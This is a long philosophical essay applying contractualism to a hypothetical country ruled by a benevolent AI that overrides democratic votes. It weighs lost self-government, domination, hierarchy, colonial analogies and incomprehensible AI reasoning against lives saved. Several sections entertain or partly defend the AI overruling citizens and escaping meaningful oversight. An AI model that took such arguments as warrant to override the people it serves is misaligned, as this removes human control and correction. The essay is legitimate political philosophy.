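This answer seems right about authorship, but it leaves open how much authorship is worth when so many people share it. Lovett and Zuehl imagine the whole country voting on whom each person should marry. They say that people would often lose, and that even those who got the spouse they wanted could easily not have. These seem good reasons not to put marriages to a vote, but they also apply to laws. A citizen loses many public votes and might easily have lost the ones she won. Lovett and Zuehl's reasoning therefore suggests that a share in the authorship of laws is worth much less than sole authorship of one's private life, which AI rule leaves alone.

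### The outvoted citizen and the one who never voted

Suppose that 3.2 million citizens vote to keep the village schools open and 2.8 million vote to close them, and the AI closes the schools. Tomas, who voted with the majority and campaigned for it, loses his share in the authorship of the decision. He loses something even when the AI follows the vote. Lovett and Zuehl discuss a country that elects a right-wing party, where a foreign power would have staged a coup if the Communists had won. They think this impairs the people's authorship, even though the people got the government they voted for. In the invented country, every vote is subject to a similar condition, because the AI would have overridden a different result if it had judged it mistaken.

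The people who voted to close the schools now have the policy they wanted, but AI rule would still deprive them of their share in the authorship of much else. Lovett and Zuehl accept that these voters would not have been authors of a decision to keep the schools open, and that people who lose votes generally get less of the value of self-government. But people who lose one vote have won earlier votes whose effects remain, and they agree with the majority about many general matters. In Lovett and Zuehl's example, people who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on Britain's National Health Service may all intend that it should exist.

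Stilz describes a similar case. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled their decision, even if he imposed the candidate she preferred. Many people would share her reaction, but part of it may come from the dean's rank or a suspicion that he knows less about the subject than the department does. A department is also small enough for one person's vote and arguments to make a real difference. Without these features, an outvoted citizen has a weaker reason to prefer the majority's mistake to the AI's better decision.

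Some people lose nearly every vote. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, gives the example of mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, where a stable Protestant majority could subordinate Catholics by democratic means while every Catholic kept the vote. Lovett and Zuehl concede that persistent minorities enjoy relatively little of the value of self-government. If an AI had taken over and ended the discrimination, most Catholics would have lost very little authorship.

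Lovett and Zuehl say that the politically apathetic miss out on the good of self-government, so a citizen who has never voted has no authorship for the AI to take away and loses only the opportunity for it. They add that people may owe one another self-government even if some would use it poorly, just as parents may owe their adult children the chance to make their own decisions. This fits Scanlon's use of generic reasons, which gives Vera a complaint even though politics bores her. But an opportunity that someone would never have taken seems a smaller loss than authorship she was enjoying.

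Stilz would count a non-voter among the makers of her state if she willingly obeyed its laws and paid her taxes. Stilz values her own university although she doesn't attend college-wide meetings and can't name all the deans. But citizens would obey laws and pay taxes under an AI too, so if willing cooperation makes someone a maker, AI rule need not stop anyone from being one. If makers have to take part in decisions, AI rule does prevent people from being makers, but those who never took part lose only the opportunity. It is hard to find a sense in which all citizens make the laws now and none of them would under the AI.

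Stilz would partly accept this. She holds that people can authentically affirm a state that isn't fully democratic, provided it protects their basic rights and leaves them free to form and express dissenting views. The citizens of the invented country have that freedom. If most of them came to value living under the AI, they would have little complaint on her account, though on Lovett and Zuehl's account they would still have lost joint authorship. Stilz also bases claims to self-determination partly on the combined interest of a large group, because one person's interest isn't enough to justify redrawing a border. Contractualists can't combine people's interests this way.

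The political philosopher David Miller raises another objection to Stilz, that accounts like hers tacitly rely on the political identities they reject. This objection matters most when people disagree about who belongs to the self-governing group. People in the invented country agree about that, so the objection does little to weaken her account here.

### A record of moral achievement

People also take pride in what their country has done. British campaigners spent decades petitioning against slavery before Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish it in most of the empire, and later generations have given Britain credit for this. If a benevolent AI had governed Britain, it would presumably have abolished slavery sooner, but the British public could have taken little credit for it.

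Epistocracy gives power to those who would decide correctly most often. Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that it is fundamentally flawed because no form of it gives a people adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. This objection applies even to rule by an AI that would decide correctly more often than any person or group of people could, whereas Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not.

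Many familiar objections to giving knowledgeable people more power lose their force against a benevolent AI. Such people may come mostly from richer families and share the prejudices of their class, but an AI has no social class. Citizens may disagree about who is wise, and whoever sets the test of wisdom can rig it, but in the test case everybody knows that the AI governs better. Giving extra votes to the educated, as Mill proposed, ranks some citizens above others, while the AI gives no citizen more power than another. Arneson notes that the ideal of social equality defended by the philosopher Niko Kolodny doesn't require citizens to have any influence over political decisions, as long as they have equal influence. That ideal seems to permit an AI that leaves everyone with none.

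Donahue's objection concerns the achievements of a people "as opposed to individuals", so a contractualist has to connect it to individuals. The argument then needs three premises: that a people achieves something morally only if its own decisions bring about something good, that AI rule leaves too little room for such decisions, and that each citizen has a reason of her own to want to belong to a people with such achievements.

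AI rule may still leave a people enough room to earn credit for its decisions. An AI that overrides only mistaken votes lets the correct ones take effect. A student pilot deserves credit for landing a plane even if her instructor would have taken the controls had she gone wrong. Likewise, a people could deserve credit for voting to end a cruel farming practice, even if the AI would have ended it anyway. But the student expects to fly alone one day, and her lessons are partly meant to prepare her for that. The citizens have no prospect of governing without the AI, and after a century of supervision it might be hard to say whether they had learned anything.

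The people's achievement is even harder to turn into a strong personal complaint. Citizens have reason to want to take part in something good that none of them could do alone, and to look back on it later. But belonging to a people that makes its own decisions also exposes them to shame, because peoples have records of moral failure too. Those who opposed a reform can hardly claim credit for it afterwards. Under AI rule, citizens keep their private liberties, so they can still achieve things together through charities, churches, unions and protest movements. They lose only the achievements that require a decision by the whole country.

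The complaint also requires others to accept something odd. A campaigner who was sorry that slavery had ended because her own side hadn't ended it would seem to care about the wrong thing. People who do right usually do it for the sake of those they help, and the credit is a by-product. Leaving abolition for Britain to achieve would have meant further years of bondage for the enslaved, who had no vote in the country that took the credit. The citizen's wish to belong to an admirable people seems a weak reason for anyone else to bear a serious burden. It has more weight where a delay would do little harm, as when a country slowly works out how to apologize for something its citizens' grandparents did.

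### Laws as the expression of a shared judgment

When someone in an office of forty people dies, the others may sign a card for the family. The card would be sent even if any one of them didn't sign, but each has a reason to sign because she wants it to express her sympathy along with everyone else's. If the manager sent a better-written card in their names without asking them, the staff would have grounds to complain. In this case, representative value doesn't depend on controlling the outcome, and sharing it among many people doesn't reduce it to almost nothing.

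Opponents of AI rule can make a similar argument about laws. Citizens have judgments about how their country should treat children, criminals and the dead. They can express some of these individually, but no citizen can single-handedly make her country refuse to execute people. That takes a law, and the law expresses the citizens' judgment only if it is in force because they judged that way. If an AI has the final word, laws are no longer in force for that reason, and each citizen loses her only means of expressing some of her convictions.

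This argument concerns what laws show about the people who live under them, whereas the argument about authorship concerns whose intentions bring the laws about. People may jointly author a rule about the width of drains, but the rule shows very little about them.

An AI might try to preserve the connection by finding out what the citizens judge and enacting it. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* offers two replies to this sort of proposal. The first is that nothing would ensure that the citizens had formed their judgments through informed debate as free and equal people. The second is that democracy involves collective decision as well as discussion, with the agency and accountability that deciding brings. People in the invented country debate freely, so the second reply is more important here. Even if the AI guessed their judgment correctly, the citizens would not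 have made the decision themselves, as with the anniversary present that a machine predicted.

The main difficulty is that laws seldom express a judgment that citizens share. A majority can even reach a verdict that conflicts with majority views on the reasons for it, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose the citizens think the state should keep the village schools open only if closing them would empty the villages and if the state ought to pay to prevent that. The citizens divide into three equal groups.

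| Citizens | Would closing the schools empty the villages? | Should the state pay to prevent that? | Keep the schools open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority view | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds of the citizens think closing the schools would empty the villages, and two thirds think the state should pay to prevent it. But two thirds also vote to close the schools. An AI meant to enact the citizens' judgment would have to choose between their vote and their reasons. Most of Tomas's fellow citizens believe the state should pay to save the villages, though he might say the country had decided against them.

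Defenders of self-government can reply that people may agree on a decision for different reasons, just as colleagues who sign a condolence card may have liked the dead man for quite different reasons. That is true, but it means we can learn much less about citizens from their law than about a husband from the anniversary present he chose.

Such expression can also have negative value. A pacifist whose country goes to war after a vote she lost may feel the war is partly hers, because her country fights in her name. Under AI rule, she could truthfully say she had no share in the decision. People with settled minority views might be relieved that the laws were no longer made in their name.

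The complaint is therefore strong only for certain laws. When nearly everyone in a country shares a moral conviction, such as that the state must not kill its prisoners, and has put it into law after long argument, each of them would lose a lot if an AI overrode that law. Citizens have no shared judgment about most taxes and regulations, so they would lose little if an AI overrode those.

### Whether anyone has a claim to a share of power

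Arneson denies that any of these losses could give people a right to political power. As an instrumentalist about democracy, he holds that a society should have whatever system of government would produce the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. Instrumentalists can support democracy in most modern countries because they expect it to work better than the alternatives. If they knew that an AI would produce better results, they would support AI rule.

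His argument depends on the fact that a vote is power over other people. According to *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a summary of his case, he begins with a general claim about any right that gives someone significant power over the lives of others. Jason Brennan, another critic of democracy, similarly distinguishes the rights to vote and run for office, which are rights to exercise or seek power over others, from civil and economic liberties, which are not. He also argues that these political rights are not particularly valuable to the people who have them.

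Arneson's reasoning is easy to sympathize with. A person doesn't gain a right to perform surgery just because doing so would express her deepest convictions about medicine. If someone else would operate better, that person should do it, for the patient's sake. Arneson can say the same about someone who wants a share in writing the criminal code. She wants to make decisions for millions of other people, and they can ask how they would benefit.

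Opponents of AI rule could reply that they need not claim a right to power, because Scanlon's procedure requires only reasons to object. Arneson may be correct that nobody begins with such a right, but each citizen may still have reason to want a share in power. Arneson could account for this within his instrumentalism. He leaves open which standards people should use to judge results, and discusses standards that concern how people relate to one another as well as how well off they are. Someone who adopted a standard of that kind could count lost authorship as a bad result of AI rule. Their remaining disagreement with contractualists would be about whether to judge the overall result or compare one person's complaint with another's.

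The comparison with surgery is also imperfect because surgeons don't operate on themselves, whereas citizens live under the laws they vote for. When citizens govern themselves as equals, they have equal power over one another.

Brennan's two points are also in tension with each other. If one vote has practically no effect, it gives a citizen practically no power over anybody else, and she loses practically nothing when it is taken away. If votes matter because large groups of citizens together control the laws, citizens hold significant power over one another, but they also share in something significant that an AI would take away. Critics of democracy can't measure votes individually to show that a vote is worthless and then measure them jointly to show that it is dangerous. Defenders who say with Lovett and Zuehl that citizens are joint authors of what their shared intentions bring about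 must likewise accept that the Protestants who voted for discrimination in Northern Ireland were joint authors of it.

Arneson's challenge survives as the claim that the more control a majority has together, the more it owes an explanation to the people its decisions harm. "We value making decisions together" is not much of an explanation to someone whom a bad decision has made poor. Some theories hold that people have a claim, whatever the results, not to be under others who have more power than they do. The philosopher David Estlund argues that even these theories have to take account of the possibility that some rulers would decide better. People still have reasons to want a share in control, but Arneson's argument means that those reasons have to compete with the reasons of everyone the decisions affect.

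### The size of the loss

The complaint about authorship is the strongest of those considered here, because it covers the widest range of decisions and doesn't depend on a citizen's chance of deciding a vote. Losing authorship is serious for people like Tomas, who regularly take part and sometimes win, and less serious for those who always lose or never vote. Since Scanlon's test works with generic reasons, the complaint's standard weight should reflect what people in general have reason to want from a share in self-government, and so should fall somewhere between these cases. The complaint about shared judgment adds some weight for a few laws that matter a great deal to people, and the complaint about moral achievement adds a little more.

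Contractualists refuse to add up different people's complaints, but one citizen can hold all of these, so hers can be added together. However, they are different reasons for caring about the same loss, and should not be counted as separate losses of equal size. A citizen who helped to pass a just law after a long campaign is an author of it, can take credit for it, and sees her judgment expressed in it, all because she and others decided the matter, which they would not do under AI rule.

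Lovett and Zuehl also accept that self-government may lose its value, or even be regrettable, when people use it to make objectionable decisions. Keeping expensive village schools is not objectionable in this sense, nor are most decisions that leave incomes lower in the prosperity version. A people that voted to persecute a minority would have a much weaker complaint if an AI overruled the vote.

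Stilz considers groups that can vote and live under a just government but persistently feel that their state isn't theirs. She thinks their interest in governing themselves can justify imposing at least moderate burdens on others, though it may not always justify heavy ones. People under AI rule would lose more than these groups lack, because their votes would no longer be binding even when they were in the majority.

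## Whether being under a benevolent superior power is itself a complaint

Citizens can lose control over their common life without anyone taking it from them. Suppose a river changes course and floods the villages, so that their schools have to close however people voted. Tomas loses his share in that decision, just as he does when the AI closes the schools. An asteroid or a harsh climate could remove many more decisions from people's control. But nobody is under the power of a river. When the AI closes the schools, Tomas seems to have the further complaint that another will has prevailed over his.

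People can have this complaint without having lost anything. A peasant under an absolute king never had control over the laws, but he can still object to being in the king's power. If being in the AI's power is grounds for the same complaint, people who lose every vote or never cast one have it as much as Tomas does, even though they have less authorship to lose.

### A kind master

A Roman slave with a kind master might do as he pleased all day and still not be free. Philosophers in the republican tradition think he is unfree because he depends on his master's will. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) sets out a current version of this view. An agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent that can interfere more or less at will dominates that choice, even if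 it never interferes. In one of Pettit's examples, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but lets her speak. Because she speaks only with his permission, she lacks liberty even though she has the latitude to speak.

Pettit avoids calling this kind of freedom "independence" because that word suggests not depending on anything at all. Everybody depends on rivers and harvests, but these have no will that could turn against anyone. His complaint rests on a generic reason people have to want their basic liberties, such as choosing where to live and whom to associate with, not to depend on someone else's goodwill.

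The citizens of the invented country keep their private liberties. But law defines these liberties, and the AI has the final say over law, so citizens have them only as long as the AI allows them. According to Pettit, a state may dominate its citizens by refusing to let them leave or by singling some of them out for worse treatment. An open border and courts that held the AI to general rules might prevent both. But a state also dominates its citizens if it can impose whatever general laws it likes regardless of their views, and AI rule gives the AI that power by definition.

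Pettit thinks that being in another's power is a cause for concern partly because the other may behave badly, but also because of the power itself, however unlikely it is to be used. Defenders of rule by this AI will say that it would never misuse its power. In the test case there is no chance of bad behavior, so only the concern about the power itself is left.

It is hard to say how serious a complaint it is merely to be under a benevolent superior power. Pettit thinks people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye and no one's power to interfere gives them good reason for fear or deference. A slave with a kind master still has such a reason, because the master may die, go bankrupt or lose his temper. But people who know that the AI ruling them is benevolent have no reason to fear or flatter it.

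Some complaint may still remain. Suppose a woman lives for fifty years as a guest in the house of a perfectly generous friend. She cooks what she likes, repaints her room, and knows that her friend will never ask her to leave. Many people in her position would still prefer a smaller house of their own. Citizens who have their liberties by permission of an AI could feel the same way, and this seems a real complaint, though a much weaker one than that of a kind master's slave. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined". Even a kind master owns a fellow human being, profits from his work and could sell him tomorrow, so our horror at the kind master is poor evidence of how bad it would be to live under a power that did none of these things.

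People who reject AI rule because it dominates them need an alternative that doesn't dominate them. One objection to republicans is that a people able to control its government must also be able to dominate each citizen. Pettit answers that voters are like drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. Voters can replace a government, but the constitution gives them no procedure for persecuting one person.

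This answer works for a country with courts and a constitution that limits what majorities may do. If the invented country settled national questions by majority vote without such limits, the 2.8 million people on the losing side could complain of being in the power of the other 3.2 million. Pettit wants people to share control equally enough that someone who gets a new prison near their home has good reason to consider it tough luck, and not a sign of anyone's ill will. People under a benevolent AI could also consider it tough luck, but their confidence that no ill will was involved would come from the AI's character, whereas Pettit wants it to come from their share of control.

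### Standing below another person

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) thinks that people in such cases object to inferiority. He holds that everyone has a claim not to stand below another person in a hierarchy, and he uses this to explain objections to paternalism and corruption as well as the case for democracy. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), he had already denied that democracy is justified because it gives people what they want or realizes a kind of self-government.

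As Pettit explains Kolodny's theory, one person may stand below another because he is in the other's power, because he has less power than the other over third parties, or because he gets less regard for no good reason. The inequality must also show in how they relate, as when the stronger person uses or welcomes his power, or the weaker one fears it or feels grateful for its kindly use. Pettit considers this further requirement a weakness. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, law and culture give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If he were entirely well-disposed toward her and regretted having this power, she would have no complaint under Kolodny's theory, even though she would still be in his power.

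Kolodny thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable when they are brief, limited to one area of life, or easy to escape. State power is none of these. He says a state is just other people "when the robes and badges are stripped away", so its citizens seem to stand below its officials. He argues that citizens need not stand below officials if impersonal reasons justify the officials' power and guide its use, if officials are subject to their own decisions, if citizens have equal opportunity to influence those decisions, and if officials have to answer to citizens. He leaves open whether all these conditions are necessary.

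On this view, people can object to the AI's rule because they have a generic reason not to want to live beneath anyone. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, asks whether Kolodny adequately explains why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves. Contractualists need such an explanation, because a complaint has to identify something bad for the person who makes it. People who live beneath others often learn to watch what they say and come to think that their own lives matter less, but a benevolent AI would try to prevent these effects. It is less clear what is bad about a low rank that has no such effects, although many people would hate to be somebody's inferior even if they lived comfortably.

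The complaint also seems to require a superior. Kolodny wants citizens to have equal influence so that none of them can point to an individual who had more. If no citizen has any influence, they can't make this complaint about one another. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that private citizens in totalitarian dictatorships also have equal political power, namely none. Those citizens can still complain, though, that the dictator has more power than they do.

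### Whether the AI can be anyone's superior

An AI that governs a country could dominate people in Pettit's sense. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings, and an AI would have to do that to govern. He also says an agent can dominate only if it is aware of its power. An AI ruler would have to keep track of what it could do, although philosophers may disagree about whether that is awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes domination as usually a kind of power over other people, but this is about who can be dominated, so it doesn't rule out domination by an AI.

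Kolodny's complaint is harder to apply to an AI, because he holds that only individual, natural persons can stand above or below one another. He thinks it is a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body such as a company. If an AI isn't a person, then its rule by itself makes nobody an inferior, even if citizens feel humbled by it.

The people who built or installed the AI may still stand above everyone else. If a cabinet of twelve installed it and can still change its aims, the AI is their instrument, and the other citizens stand below the twelve much as they would under any junta. If the twelve gave up all access on the first day, the AI has since overruled them as often as anyone else. They once had enormous power over their fellow citizens, who can object to how they used it. But Kolodny thinks people can be superior or inferior only within a genuine relationship,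 and after a century the twelve would be dead. The people who wrote an old constitution don't stand above anyone alive today, even if nobody can amend it.

The answer may be different if the AI is a person. Kolodny's restriction to natural persons would still exclude it, but his reason for excluding companies doesn't apply to a single artificial individual with its own point of view. He traces the dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by symbols and self-consciousness. People might well place an AI in such a hierarchy if it talked to them, gave them orders and accepted their thanks. If so, AI rule would be an extreme case of subordination, because the AI's power would be permanent, far-reaching and inescapable. The AI would have good impersonal reasons for its decisions, but it would not have to answer to citizens for them, and citizens would have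 no influence.

An AI that was a person would also owe the citizens a justification for overruling them, as anyone who makes decisions for others does. And it would have complaints of its own, which the test case has so far excluded by assumption. A ban on AI rule would burden it only lightly, because nobody has a strong claim to govern other people. It might have a stronger complaint against permitting AI rule if its makers had designed it to manage other people's affairs forever, without asking it or letting it resign. Even though it governed, they would have treated it as a servant.

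If the AI isn't a person, the people who install and maintain it owe a justification for its rule. They owe it to later generations too, which would become important if nobody could change the AI anymore. Pettit points out that people can have a complaint even when nobody has wronged them, as long as some agent, such as the state, can put things right. For a citizen born sixty years after the installation, the only such agent would be the AI. She could only complain that the installers, by then probably dead, should not have left her in that position.

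### A just foreign government

Benign colonial rule is the closest human parallel. Valentini (2015), in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, imagines that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without asking the Canadians and governs it reasonably justly, protecting everyone's civil liberties and giving Canadians equal rights to take part in the new union's politics. In a variant closer to AI rule, Sweden makes the Canadians richer but gives them no effective vote. Most people would feel that something is wrong in both cases.

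Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that even benign colonialism creates a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. The colonizers deny them those terms by forming the association unilaterally, and again if they keep the decisions for themselves. Valentini objects that the principle behind this view is either too broad or about the wrong thing. If it is wrong to control individuals without their consent, then a policeman wrongs an attacker by stopping him, and nearly every government wrongs nearly everyone. If the wrong is to control a collective without its consent, then taking over a tyranny wrongs the tyrannical state, even when its subjects would welcome the change. Han van Wietmarschen argues in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) that these are not the only two options.

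Valentini doubts that there is a distinctive procedural wrong here and suggests why people might think there is one. Real takeovers are usually violent and predatory, so people have learned to condemn all takeovers, including imaginary ones that harm nobody. The same could be true of people's unease about AI rule, since all the absolute rulers they know of were human. But as Valentini concedes, the Swedish takeover still seems wrong to many people who accept that it is harmless. One explanation, from Stilz, is that people have an interest in seeing their institutions as their own creation. Another is that a takeover disrespects people by ignoring their accepted way of making decisions, much as jumping a queue is disrespectful in Britain.

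Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, compares colonized people to someone under hypnosis. They still act as a group when they pay taxes and obey laws, but the group's actions aren't truly their own, because outsiders make the decisions. He thinks this is true even when the colonizers leave many decisions to local people. In 1926, the British governor of Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, set up local authorities under traditional leaders and said he wanted the people to take part in government. Renzo argues that colonial rule would have wronged them even if this had worked as the governor hoped. He adds that colonizers claim a right to control the colony, which would mean they owe its people no apology for overruling them.

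An AI that usually follows the vote but overrules mistakes resembles that kind of colonial rule. But the AI leaves people's deliberation alone and only stops their decision from taking effect, whereas hypnosis changes how a person decides. Renzo also holds that only people committed to making decisions together suffer this wrong. Vera may not be committed to that, although Scanlon's generic reasons would still give her a complaint.

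Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan think the fundamental wrong of colonialism is that colonizers deny the colonized autonomy, regarding them as similar to children. In *What’s (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, Weltman replies that colonizers don't have this attitude in every case of obviously wrongful colonialism. The table shows which of these explanations would also apply to AI rule.

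| What is wrong with benign colonial rule | Whether this is also wrong with AI rule |
|---|---|
| Outsiders impose it without agreement (Ypi) | Yes, if the installers act without the people's authorization |
| Some people have more say than others (Ypi) | Only if the AI is a person or some people control it |
| The people can't see their institutions as their own (Stilz) | Yes, for as long as they feel this way |
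| Others make the community's decisions (Renzo) | Yes, although Renzo has in mind another political community |
| It ignores the accepted way of deciding (Valentini) | Yes at first, but less once people accept the AI |
| The rulers regard the people as children (Agrawal and Buchanan) | Less clearly, since the AI ranks no group of humans below another |
| Real colonizers killed, enslaved and robbed people | No |

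Stilz and Renzo's explanations describe the loss of shared authorship, so opponents of AI rule can't count them as a complaint separate from that loss. The objection to imposing a government without people's agreement is partly separate, but it concerns how AI rule begins, and its strength depends on why people have reason to want to be asked.

Inequality between people is a different complaint from lost authorship, but it may not apply to an AI. Two neighboring countries could have identical laws and incomes, with one governed by officials elected by voters five thousand kilometers away and the other by an AI that no human controls. People in the first country can ask why those voters should decide for them as well as for themselves, but no human has that power over people in the second. If foreign rule seems worse, as it probably will to most people, then benign colonial rule is wrong partly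 because it places some human beings above others.

### Explanations that nobody can follow

Colonized people could at least argue with their rulers, and often used the rulers' own principles against them. Arguing with an AI far more intelligent than any human might be impossible. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. When citizens demand reasons, hold officials to account or contest a decision, they rely on being able to evaluate what their rulers did.

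Rost looks at institutions whose members know more than the people who oversee them. Central bankers understand monetary policy better than most legislators, but legislators have economists on their staff, can see whether inflation is on target, and can replace the bank's leaders. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. He then imagines a superintelligent AI that humans can override and whose limited mandate they must periodically renew. Even this AI fails four of his six tests. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures, by keeping the AI's mandate from growing and preventing a single failure from being catastrophic. But he doesn't think they could enable a government to justify itself to people who can't follow its reasoning, or enable people to contest the decisions of something that greatly outperforms them. He also expects several checks to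 fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to judge the AI's work.

Rost considers the objection that his tests were bound to count against such an AI because they come from democratic theory. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. This isn't fully convincing, because humans run all of those institutions, and the objection is that the tests are unfair to a ruler that isn't human. His better reply is to ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the AI or with a theory that wasn't designed for such a case.

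Rost's argument depends on a distinction between secret reasoning and reasoning that humans can't understand. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so people could have understood it if the company had disclosed it. People might see every step of a superintelligent AI's reasoning and still not understand it. Rost expects this because he thinks such an AI's advantage in governing would come from doing things that human minds can't. That may not follow, since mathematicians can often check a proof that none of them could have found, and an AI might likewise discover policies whose merits people could understand once it had pointed them out.

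If some of the AI's reasons are beyond everyone's understanding, they could still be good reasons. A three-year-old can't understand why she needs an injection, but her parents are justified in having the doctor give it. They can explain it to her when she is older, though, whereas the citizens will never be able to understand these reasons. Scanlon thinks it is valuable for people to be able to justify their conduct to one another, and an explanation that nobody can follow doesn't give the citizens that relation with their ruler, however good it is.

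But citizens don't need to understand everything. A patient who accepts an anesthetic may not know how it works, but she knows what it is for and that patients usually wake up. If an AI bans a food additive because of ten thousand interacting causes, people can still understand that the ban is meant to prevent cancer, and they can see whether cancer becomes rarer. This may be enough to justify the ban to them. Rost himself suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results.

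It would be different if the AI shortened the sentences for arson and lengthened those for fraud, on moral grounds that no human could grasp. People would not know what result to look for. A man serving a longer sentence would have only the AI's word that it had given his interests the same weight as everyone else's. People have a generic reason to want to be able to check this, even if the AI is fair, because otherwise they can't see for themselves that their lives counted in the decision.

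This complaint applies more to decisions about a country's aims than to decisions about how to achieve an aim everyone understands. In the version where the AI overrules citizens to save lives, they may not know how it worked out that a measure would prevent deaths, but they can understand its aim.

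## Loss of control weighed against the harm that AI rule would prevent

In the lives version of the invented country, AI rule makes nobody richer but saves 30,000 people a year. Suppose voters have rejected a plan to replace old water pipes because it would raise their taxes, and Ana, who is nine, will die of an infection from the water. If the AI overrides the vote, it protects her from a decision in which she had no say. Most of those who voted against the new pipes would have come to no harm, so the AI isn't overruling them for their own good, and Scanlon's conditions for justified paternalism don't settle whether the override is justified.

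AI rule is still partly paternalistic, because many of the people it saves voted for the policies that would have killed them. But everyone in a town drinks the same water, so the AI can't let these voters run the risk they chose without making Ana run it too.

### One life against one share of control

Contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's. Tomas, the lifelong party member, has about as much to lose from AI rule as any citizen, since he would give up his share in making the laws for the rest of his life. Ana's complaint against a ban on AI rule is that she would die at nine. She would not live to vote, so the ban wouldn't even preserve for her the self-government it preserves for Tomas. Her complaint is clearly stronger than his, even if we give lost control the full weight it has for him.

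Tomas might reply that he doesn't owe her so large a sacrifice. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires people to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if they can do so by "a slight or even moderate sacrifice". A lifetime without political control may be a greater sacrifice than that. But Elizabeth Ashford, who co-wrote the entry, argues that similar reasoning supports a stricter principle, which would require even a great sacrifice, such as giving away most of one's income, if it is much less bad than what it prevents. Tomas would keep his income, his work and his evenings, so he would give up less under the AI than Ashford's principle might require.

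Tomas could also say that his share of control belongs to him, much as his kidneys do. Scanlon (2021), in *Contractualism and Justification*, discusses why people may keep their organs even when others would gain more years of life from them, while hospitals may give scarce organs from the dead to the patients who would gain the most years. One possible explanation is that people have stronger reason to object to losing what they already have than to not receiving it, provided nobody has good reason to object to how they came to have it. Another is that taking an organ means cutting into someone's body, which has no counterpart in politics. The first explanation gives Tomas some support, since he already has a vote. But his vote, unlike a kidney, gives him some power over other people, including a say in what comes out of Ana's tap.

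### Why the losses don't add up

Ten million people, including Tomas, would lose control, but contractualists don't allow their losses to be added together and weighed against Ana's death. In Scanlon's transmitter-room case, they would stop the football broadcast to end Jones's pain, however many people were watching. Parfit's *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* quotes Scanlon as giving the sum of the viewers' pleasures no weight because "there is no individual who enjoys these benefits". If a million viewers each miss a quarter of an hour, the total is 250,000 hours, but no one person bears that loss.

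Scanlon also had a reason that didn't depend on the example. He thought people who wrong others in the way his theory describes feel a distinctive remorse when they realize that a particular person had an objection they could not answer. Someone who left Jones in pain would have to justify this to Jones by pointing only to viewers who would each otherwise have been disappointed for fifteen minutes.

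Contractualists usually tell this story to show that their theory protects an individual against a crowd. But in the lives version, the individual is Ana, and the crowd is the citizens who want to keep governing themselves. Ten million people each lose only one share of control, so if one share matters less than a life, ten million shares can't outweigh one life either. Even an AI that saved a single child, and otherwise governed exactly as well as the voters, could then take permanent control of the country.

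It is hard to believe that people could reasonably reject AI rule to keep self-government if others would die as a result. Their objection might be tolerable if losing self-government were nearly as bad as dying, because Scanlon's 1998 book allowed the number of people affected to count when one burden is not much smaller than another. People have died for their countries' independence, but they were usually fighting rulers who also robbed and imprisoned them. And a soldier's willingness to die for self-government doesn't show that he could ask a nine-year-old to die for it.

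In 2021 Scanlon let the number of people affected matter more. Suppose rescuers can save either a group of twenty people or a separate group of five. He now thinks that none of the five could reasonably insist on being saved, because each of the twenty has an equally strong reason to want their own group saved instead. He does not add the twenty people's reasons together into one larger reason. He still thinks that Jones, who is receiving painful shocks in a television transmitter room, can insist on being rescued even if this interrupts a match for many viewers, because their reasons are so different from his.

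This revision helps the AI's defenders first, because Tomas must now consider 30,000 people a year, not only Ana. It helps opponents only if losing a share in self-government, unlike missing a football match, is serious enough that many people's losses can count against a life. Scanlon gives no formula for deciding this, and concedes that his theory now explains less. According to Murphy's *Nonlegislative Justification*, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace also worries that admitting numbers blurs a person's claim, which he thinks is clearest when it depends on what a principle means for that person's life, compared with what the alternatives mean for other individuals.

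### A yearly risk of 3 in 1,000

So far, Ana's complaint has been ex post, meaning that it depends on what finally happens to her. Such complaints would rule out much more than self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver kills him while he is walking his dog. His death is worse than the inconvenience that any one person would suffer without cars. If he may complain ex post, he can reject a principle that permits driving, and someone like him can reject every other useful activity that is bound to kill someone in a large population.

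The alternative is to measure complaints ex ante, by the prospects that people face beforehand. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defended a version of this view. Scanlon had favored ex post complaints in his 1998 book, but he wrote in 2021 that Frick had argued convincingly for assessing the benefit of safety measures ex ante, as a reduction in each person's risk. Measured this way, Bob's complaint is that driving exposed him to a small chance of death. He also benefited from driving all his life, so he probably could not reasonably reject it.

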